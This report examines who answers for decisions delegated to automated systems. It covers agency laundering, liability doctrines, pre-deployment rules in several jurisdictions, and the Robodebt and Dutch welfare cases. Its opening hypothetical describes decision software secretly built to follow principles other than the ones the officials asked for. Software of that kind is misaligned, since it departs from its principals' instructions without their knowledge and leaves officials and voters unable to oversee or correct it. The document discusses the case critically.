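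The same idea can be applied to government. In one example, a company supplies software for high-stakes public decisions, and its chief executive has the software follow sounder principles than the ones the officials asked for. The community benefits, but the officials don't know why. This is awkward for anyone who judges delegation only by its results, because the officials can't defend principles they don't know about and voters can't remove the chief executive.

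### How a policy becomes a purchase

An agency can also lose control of its policy through ordinary procurement. Suppose a housing agency wants to rank families with children above people leaving hospital. If it proposed this as a policy, hospitals and patients' groups would probably object. But it could get the same ranking by buying a "prioritisation tool" whose default settings give extra weight to children. The tender covers price, security and delivery dates. The procurement officer checks that the purchase is lawful and good value, and the council sees one line in the IT budget. Nobody has to consider whether the ranking is right. If someone later asks who chose it, the agency can say that the vendor designed the score, and the vendor can say that the agency accepted the settings.

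A contract between the parties can settle who pays if the tool fails, but a claimant can't learn from it who decided that she should wait longer.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* uses the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people treat an AI system as if it could bear it. An AI system can't bear responsibility because its operator can reset or rewrite it and it has no lasting reason to fear a penalty. The paper argues that ethics sinks are avoidable and come from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. An agency should therefore place every vendor and consultancy under an official whose own superiors answer to the public, and buy only systems whose outputs its staff can verify. The paper also warns against depending on a single supplier, which might go bankrupt, abandon the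 product or exploit the agency's dependence. A dependent agency would struggle to reverse its choice.

The requirement to verify outputs is easier to meet for some tasks than others. The paper's example is software that highlights disputed points in two documents, which an official can check by reading them. She has no comparable way to check a forecast that a child will come to harm, because nobody yet knows whether it is correct. She can answer for relying on the forecasting tool if she has good evidence of its past performance, but that is a weaker form of control than the paper seems to require.

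### Agency laundering

An organisation may also benefit from the confusion. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals hide illegal income by mixing it with legal income. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows will abolish it, and then says that the committee decided. A person or organisation launders its agency when it meets five conditions:

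1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives another person, process or system a part in causing what happens there.
3. It presents that person, process or system as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events that it is responsible for.

One of their test cases is the Houston school district, which used a commercial system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS scored teachers using their pupils' test results. The district was responsible for dismissals and defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, which is not the same as a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test results. Teachers were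 therefore losing their jobs for being "ineffective" when their EVAAS scores could not show that they were. They also could not easily have a score checked, because each score depended on the others and correcting one meant recalculating them all.

Houston is a less clear case than the committee. The district did not hide its use of EVAAS and gave a public reason for it. The reason was bad, but giving a bad account is different from concealing one, and the fifth condition covers both. Rubel and colleagues also leave open how far laundering has to be intentional.

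They are clearer about what an honest choice to delegate would look like. Suppose an agency replaces arbitrary human assessments of defendants with a risk tool and openly admits the tool's biases. They argue that this isn't laundering, because the agency must answer for its decision to deploy the tool, and that decision is in plain view.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This person is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over the system. Rubel and colleagues argue that an organisation can launder its agency through a human reviewer as easily as through software. They cite Ben Wagner's work on people who have a formal role in an automated system but lack the time or training to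 perform it properly. A referee who has five minutes to approve an AI system's ruling could easily be in that position.

The practice also breaks an old understanding in government. According to *A Moral Agency Framework*, officials traditionally accept limits on their discretion, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. An agency that tells caseworkers to follow a score and then disciplines them when the score is wrong takes away their discretion but still blames them.

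### How the law can reach the chooser

A court can make an organisation pay for harm without deciding whether it should have delegated the task. Under *vicarious liability*, one party is legally responsible for another's wrongful act because of their relationship. If a driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making a delivery, his employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained him carefully. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault.

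*Direct negligence* concerns the organisation's own carelessness. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss negligent hiring, where an organisation selects an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where it fails to monitor or control the agent. Another ground is negligent entrustment, as when a parent lends a car to a child who isn't fit to drive it.

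| Ground | What the organisation did wrong | Does it judge the choice to delegate? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Perhaps nothing, since it answers for another's act | No |
| Negligent selection | Chose without reasonable checks | Yes, as a choice of this person or system |
| Negligent entrustment | Handed over a task to someone or something it should have known was unfit | Yes, and most directly |
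| Negligent supervision | Failed to watch or correct what happened afterwards | Only the decision to carry on |

These doctrines developed for people, and courts can apply them to software only by analogy. Gabison and Xian note that today's AI agents can't consent to a relationship with the organisation that uses them, which is one reason many scholars prefer to treat their failures as defects in a product. Product liability falls mainly on suppliers, so it may not apply to the organisation that chose the system.

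Negligence also covers less than accountability does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* asks whether letting a computer make decisions might itself be negligent, but warns that focusing on who must pay compensation neglects other parts of responsibility, such as answerability. A negligence claim generally requires an injury. If an agency carefully tests a system it has no authority to use, and the system harms nobody, there may be no claim.

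Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses economic reasoning to determine how much care each party should take. He stresses that using AI is often "an active choice". A doctor who relies on it to read scans could have kept treating patients without it, while a patient may not know it is involved. The developer should therefore tell the doctor what she needs to know to judge the system, and the law should expect more care from her as that information improves. If the patient is harmed and could have done nothing to prevent it, responsibility should move to the developer and the doctor.

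Herbosch doesn't conclude that the doctor and the developer should always bear the full cost. Better diagnosis may benefit people who never pay either of them, and full liability could discourage both from offering it. He suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies could cover part of the cost. This would answer the worry that liability pushes organisations to keep a worse human process just because nobody sues them for it.

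### Liability by stage

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, tries to sort out who is responsible by tracing human intentions through five stages. Someone chooses the objective that a model will learn to pursue. A developer selects the data and trains the model. A deployer then decides where to use it, on whom and with what safeguards, and a user gives it instructions. Once the model is in use, its operators and users have a duty to watch for harm and correct it.

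At each stage, a court would ask whether the conduct was attributable to that party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how large the party's share of responsibility should be. A party can be responsible without having intended the particular output. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's manufacturer chooses the number of sides and how they are balanced, though not how the die lands. Similarly, a developer answers for the kinds of harm its design makes foreseeable. A clear warning can shift some of that responsibility to whoever uses the model anyway.

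If a lender used a general-purpose chatbot to refuse loans, the developer might answer for the chatbot's known tendency to invent facts, and the lender for using it on loans. Neither could escape responsibility on the grounds that the lender hadn't built the chatbot or that the developer had never met the borrower. Job applicants who sue hiring-software vendors make a related argument that the vendor acted as the employer's agent.

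Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, treats the choice of application as part of the deployment stage. The choice to delegate belongs there, but so do instructions, safeguards and warnings. A court might therefore find that the lender had configured the chatbot carefully and never ask why the lender needed one. Tracing intentions also identifies who was involved more easily than it settles how much each should pay. Hilbert acknowledges this and suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. He would also presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, because victims can rarely examine how it works.

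### Where blame goes when it leaves the machine

Jurors, who decide many of these questions in the United States, may want to blame the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online. Each acted as a juror in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company behind the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

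In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, or 36%, gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Three people who began with identical answers for the leaked manuscript then did quite different things with its share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
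| One raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

How often blame "leaks" depends on which of these counts as normal. If the company should absorb the AI system's whole share, as an employer does with an employee's, then blame leaked in 71 of 97 sets of answers, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. The other standard is proportional. If the AI system had *a*% of the fault and another party had *s*%, that party's new share should be

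100*s* / (100 − *a*)

By this measure, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 sets of answers (27%). Much of the larger figure therefore comes from people scaling up the shares they had already given, so the smaller figure is better evidence that removing the machine changes whom people blame.

Blame that shifts to the user is sometimes fair. In the manuscript case, the user was an editor who had given an author's work to an AI system, and one participant complained that he had "farmed out that labor". He chose to delegate, so it was sensible to blame him for that choice. None of the four cases had a caseworker following a manager's orders, so the experiment doesn't show whether jurors would blame the caseworker or the manager. The participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate.

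Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover full compensation from either. This would help when the user has no money, but not when jurors have shifted the blame to the victim. Jurors who knew about such a rule might also find fault with a company just to get the victim paid. In a third round, participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change who pays. These participants crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned about purely proportional rules.

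### One name on the decision

Before an AI system starts, an organisation could name one senior person to answer for the choice to use it. Rubel and colleagues borrow an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a captain is responsible for a ship's safety because of the captain's role. A director with a similar role would have a strong reason to ask what a vendor's score measures before approving it. Claimants, auditors and councillors would know whom to question, and the director could not refer them to the vendor instead.

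The usual objection is that this produces a scapegoat. The director may have inherited the contract, or signed it because a minister had already announced the system. When the system fails, the agency can dismiss her and keep the software. She would then be in a moral crumple zone too, only higher up the organisation. Her colleagues may also take less care if they know she will get the blame.

These are good reasons to be careful about whom an agency names and when. The agency should name the person who will answer for the choice before it chooses a vendor, and give her the money to test the system and the power to stop it. She should keep a record of what the vendor and her own staff told her, so that anyone who misled her has to answer for that. Naming her should not release the agency from paying compensation or excuse a manager who gave caseworkers too little time. A forum can also ask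 whether her refusal would have stopped the purchase. If it would have gone ahead anyway, the forum should question whoever could have stopped it.

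## What does the law require before a system is put to use?

Several governments now require organisations to put certain information in writing before they start using an AI system. Most of these rules cover how the organisation will manage the risks. Only a few require it to explain why it is automating a decision and what else it considered, and those are mostly internal government policies rather than statutes. This matters because naming a director to answer for a system does little good if nobody can make her explain why the agency wanted it.

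### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one of the Regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect.

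In guidelines adopted in 2017, EU data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation needs an exception before it starts, whether or not anyone objects. It can automate a decision covered by the article if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must also be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

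The contract exception requires some comparison with alternatives. Under the same guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" if the organisation could reach its goal by other effective and less intrusive means. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might meet this test, while a bank with enough staff to read its loan applications might not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would remove the comparison. The original text was still in force in October 2026. The other two exceptions don't require the organisation to consider alternatives.

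Organisations sometimes split a decision so that neither part looks solely automated. One company calculates a score, and another has an employee act on it. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord using it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to credit agencies as well as lenders. But the ruling doesn't require a lender to explain why it relies on the score rather than on its own staff.

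The UK has relaxed its version of these rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means, provided that they give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The Secretary of State can make regulations that add to these safeguards or specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

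If software refuses a woman's housing claim, she can use these safeguards to have a person review it, but not to make the agency explain why it automated refusals. The safeguards don't apply at all if a caseworker was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the software strongly influenced the result.

The case for the UK's approach is that organisations can improve slow services without first proving that they need software, while anyone harmed can still get help. This argument would be persuasive for routine decisions, but these articles cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the wider law "patchy and confused". The committee was more concerned about developers than deployers. It complained that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations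 that use their systems, and that those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

### Assessments of risk

Article 35 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. This includes using extensive profiling to make significant decisions about them. The organisation must describe its purpose, assess the risks and plan safeguards. It must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to the purpose. The UK regulator's template has a question on whether there is another way to achieve the same outcome.

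A conscientious organisation could use that question to reconsider the whole project. But the necessity test applies to the processing of personal data, which caseworkers do too. A housing agency could show that it needs claimants' income records without showing that software rather than a caseworker should use them. The agency also doesn't have to publish the assessment, and it must consult the regulator only if it finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. An agency satisfied with its safeguards may therefore never have to defend them to anyone.

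Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, public benefits, policing and migration. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private manufacturer that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to complete the assessment.

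The deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- who is likely to be affected
- what harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer doesn't have to give a reason for using AI or describe any alternative. A city that bought a system because a neighbouring city had one could still complete every item in the assessment truthfully. The city must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need the authority's approval to start using the system.

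Deployers also have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 27.

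California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology apply to businesses, not government. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, jobs and health care. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and according to Rijo, the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. Before using the technology on someone, a business must tell them its specific purpose. Under a separate duty to assess risks, the business must identify the benefits it expects and weigh them against the risks to people's privacy. Vague purposes such as "improving our services" aren't enough.

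A California business must therefore explain more than a deployer must under Article 27, though it still doesn't have to compare the technology with anything else. People can also often opt out of having the technology used in their own case. A business that honours opt-outs has to keep another way of making the decision, which would also make it easier to abandon the technology later. But it can avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

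### Forms that require reasons

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that now includes a section on their reasons for automating. The assessment supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a mandatory government policy. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the policy covers systems that support an officer as well as those that decide alone, so a department can't avoid the questionnaire by having someone sign each decision.

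Canadian federal departments could once name a business goal, such as lower costs, without having to explain why they needed automation to achieve it. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, staff at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, identified this gap in their *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, written for consultation. They found that departments had sometimes adopted AI without a clear need, because automation was popular as an innovative solution. In 2019–20, about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way.

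Bitar and colleagues proposed adding questions to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment rather than creating a separate requirement to justify automation, because they thought general criteria for a good justification would be hard to define and apply consistently. The questions appear in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). A department must report its current performance, predict how the system will change it, and describe any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's aims. It must also state whether it considered non-automated processes and what would happen if it didn't deploy the system.

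This is close to the justification academic critics want from agencies, and it also covers the drawbacks of *not* automating. A year later, an auditor could check the predicted improvement against the department's results.

However, the form is easier to satisfy than it looks. A department that considered a non-automated process must explain why it preferred automation, but one that didn't can tick "No" and is not asked why. One of the motives it can tick is to "use innovative approaches", which would justify almost any purchase. The listed consequences of not deploying the system are all bad, such as a slower or more expensive service, so a department that expects no harm from waiting has to write that under "Other".

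The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, scores a department's answers to 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, the project's risk score falls by 15%. The final score, as a percentage, puts the project in one of four levels, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%.

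Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules for a system depend on its impact level. A project that scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is Level III, or "high impact". If the department also scores 62 points for mitigation, the project's risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it becomes Level II. At Level III, a person must make the final decision in each case and the department's most senior official must approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. At Level IV, only the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can approve the system.

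A better privacy plan doesn't strengthen a weak reason for automating, though it is reasonable to reward good safeguards. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk can make a project look safer.

A department must complete the form when it starts designing the system and again before launch, and must publish the final version so that outsiders can read the department's reasons before the system handles a case. Compliance was uneven at first. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their review, departments had published only five assessments since 2019, some of them after launch, and the Secretariat had disciplined nobody under the Directive. The pandemic and the exclusion of older systems partly explain the low number.

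In the United States, federal agencies follow rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. OMB presumes that the rules cover AI used to decide applications for federal benefits and access to public housing.

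Before deploying such a system, an agency must state the system's purpose and expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". It must also estimate the costs and consider the possible effects of using AI and of not using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews this assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. An agency that doesn't follow the required practices must stop using the system. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of these rules.

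The Biden administration's 2024 OMB memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies that couldn't quantify the benefits of AI to show that it suited the task better than "alternative strategies". It also directed agencies not to use AI if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) emphasise how much of the structure survived the change of president, including the rule that agencies must comply with the requirements or stop using the AI. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum.

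The change of wording matters more for the choice to delegate than that continuity suggests. An agency must now always compare AI with its existing process, which is an improvement. But it no longer has to consider any other option, such as a clearer application form. The stopping rule also now depends on whether the agency followed the practices rather than on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

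Australia's impact assessment tool for government agencies is also policy rather than statute, though the government plans to legislate on automated decisions. The tool's guidance on *Accountability* advises agencies to consider how a human decision-maker will remain responsible, whether that person can override the system, and what records will show their reasoning. It also advises agencies to check that the system fits the discretion the law gives that person. These steps help establish who answers for decisions once the system is running. The 2024 pilot framework that preceded the tool dealt more directly with the choice to use AI, because it had agencies outline non-AI ways to solve their problem.

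Some officials will surely fill in the form only after they have decided. Even so, Bitar and colleagues suggested that the stated reasons could help a court review an automated decision.

### The duty to inquire

English courts can sometimes examine a public body's reliance on AI without any special AI law. They would start from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

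The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and then taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. Although the minister knew about the teachers' threat, he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers. Lawyers call the obligation to get enough information the *Tameside* duty.

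In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that this duty covers decisions that officials make with AI. (A different Huq doubts that there should be a right to a human decision.) In his view, if a system materially influences a decision, officials should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. Applying the duty this way would help claimants whom Article 22C doesn't cover because a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

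Courts set a high threshold for finding a breach, though. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court explained that it is mainly up to the public body to decide what to look into and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, and the missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it.

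The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks that courts can keep the present standard, because the more an official depends on a system, the more important information about its reliability becomes to a rational decision. He can also draw on *Balajigari*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that having the right information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

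Huq's reading is plausible, but it is an academic argument that courts may not accept. Even if they did, an agency could probably meet the standard fairly easily. A housing agency that followed a vendor's score without any evidence that it worked for claimants like its own would struggle to meet it. An agency that had read a validation study and run a short trial would probably succeed, even if a much better trial had been affordable. It might also succeed without having considered any alternative, since a suitable and reliable system can still be unnecessary.

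Lord Diplock's point about asking the right question could also apply to what a system predicts. Suppose a statute requires the agency to decide who is in greatest need, but the agency buys a tool that predicts who will keep up a tenancy. Even if the agency tests those predictions carefully, it has investigated the wrong question. A claimant could then challenge the choice of system rather than its accuracy.

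Litigation is still an unreliable way to get a justification. Someone has to learn that the agency used the system, find a lawyer and usually bring a claim within three months. If she wins, the court will often send the decision back to the agency, which may reach the same result and document it better. She generally can't bring this kind of claim against a private lender.

### The regimes compared

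Canada's policy comes closest to requiring departments to publicly defend the choice to delegate, although a department can comply without having considered an alternative. It is also the only one of these regimes that requires some systems to get approval from outside the organisation before they start.

| Regime | Trigger | Must the deployer give reasons and alternatives? | Who sees them? | Who can say no? |
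|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Only to show that automation is necessary for a contract | A regulator or court, if it investigates | Regulator or court |
| GDPR, Article 35 (EU and UK) | High-risk use of personal data | Partly: why it needs to process the data | Usually only the organisation | Regulator |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A solely automated decision with significant effects | No | Nobody | Regulator or court, if safeguards are missing |
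| EU AI Act, Article 27, from 2 December 2027 | First use of most Annex III systems by public bodies and some private deployers | No, only risks and safeguards | The market surveillance authority gets the assessment | Nobody has to approve the use in advance |
| Canada's Directive | A system that makes or supports a federal administrative decision | Yes, but "No" is an acceptable answer on alternatives | The public | Senior official at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV (2023 version) |
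| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in a federal agency | Yes, but compared only with the existing process | An internal reviewer and the official who accepts the risk | That official |
| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | A business largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Purpose and benefits, but not alternatives | Consumers see the purpose, and regulators can request the assessment | Often the consumer, by opting out |
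| Australia's assessment tool | AI use in a government agency | The 2024 pilot included non-AI alternatives | The agency | The agency |
| *Tameside* duty (England and Wales) | Someone challenges a public body's decision in court | No, but the body must have made reasonable inquiries | The court | The court, after the decision |

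## How have choices to automate been judged in welfare?

Welfare agencies automated early, mostly before any law required them to explain why they did so. Courts and inquiries have since examined several of their systems. These cases are well known mainly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often automation fails. But an inquiry can reveal what officials knew when they chose to automate.

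### Robodebt

Australia pays income support each fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people declared with their tax records. Staff investigated the most suspicious discrepancies, about 20,000 files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

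The scheme that became known as Robodebt removed most of that work. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the official inquiry's overview. The scheme sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain any gap between the two sets of records. If they didn't reply, or confirmed their employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then treated the result as their real income in each fortnight.

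Suppose a woman claims benefit for 13 fortnights, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next 13. She reports everything correctly. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The system spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, so it credits her with A$1,000 in each, and for the 13 on benefit it calculates an overpayment of

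13 × 0.5 × (26,000/26 − 100) = A$5,850

She earned nothing in those fortnights and owes nothing. The system would also add a 10% penalty.

Officials at Human Services devised the scheme to save money. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that they should develop it, and Cabinet approved it for that year's budget. It covered 866,857 possible overpayments and was expected to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package would save over five years. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

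They also knew about the legal problem. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the Department of Social Services obtained advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The document Morrison signed warned that the law would need to change. Less than two weeks later, the draft Cabinet proposal said no legislation was required and did not mention averaging.

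Pilots in 2015 then showed that only about 40% of people contacted the department. At that rate, it could expect more than half a million of its planned reviews to go ahead without hearing from the person. The department launched the full scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files staff used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online process had debts based on averaging.

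The government continued to raise debts solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The inquiry later calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, had to establish who set up the government's scheme, how and why, so it judged the choice to delegate as well as the debts. Its 2023 report found that averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In a passage quoted by North Coast Voices, it rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established way of working. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed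 silent. A later minister, Alan Tudge, was found to have abused his power by using claimants' information in the media to discourage criticism.

Robodebt's software applied a simple, fixed rule and made no predictions. The rule, income averaging, was not the one Parliament had passed. Staff had used averaging before, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. The new scheme applied it automatically to anyone who failed to disprove the resulting figure. Although a defender of automation could blame the lawbreaking rather than the computer, no agency could have done this to hundreds of thousands of people by hand.

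### Consequences, and a law still to come

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court.

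It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, as ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare charities, reported with dismay. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigators blamed departmental failings for Morrison not realising that the advice he received was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the finding as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. The two inquiries disagree about him, but the second examined whether six people were corrupt and expressly did not reopen the scheme as a whole, so its finding leaves open whether he should have questioned the scheme before approving it.

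The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, and the government accepted both recommendations. In April, ministers announced in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that the Attorney-General's Department was developing legislation with safeguards and transparency requirements. They want the legislation to create an "enabling environment" for automation. In July, the government included the framework in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* but gave no date for a bill.

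On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill, which would settle part of the choice to delegate by law. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. The Ombudsman could audit systems, and the public could look them up in a register.

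Chaney's main example is a tool that decides how much home support older Australians receive. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that for most of a year, staff could not override the tool's results even when they thought the results were wrong. The government has since agreed to a fix, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

### Two Dutch systems

In 2013, amid political alarm about benefit fraud, the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to score claims for childcare benefit. Staff then checked the claims with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff weren't told why it had picked out a claim, so they began each check suspecting the claim without knowing why.

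Much of the harm came afterwards, when the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a minor mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. One of the authority's lawyers warned in a 2017 memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but managers did not act on the memo. The state has since recognised well over 30,000 parents as victims.

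A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The committee focused on how harshly the tax authority had recovered benefits. The data protection authority examined the model and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, partly for using nationality in a discriminatory way. Both bodies judged what the tax authority had done to parents, but neither focused on why it needed a model to choose whom to suspect. A model that didn't use nationality could still have sent families into the same ruinous process.

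A Dutch court came closer to that question in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication). The Ministry of Social Affairs ran SyRI to help municipalities and other agencies find benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The system combined records on work, debts, housing, education and much else, and flagged people for investigation. Parliament authorised it even though the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had objected that it was hard to think of any personal data the system could not use. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

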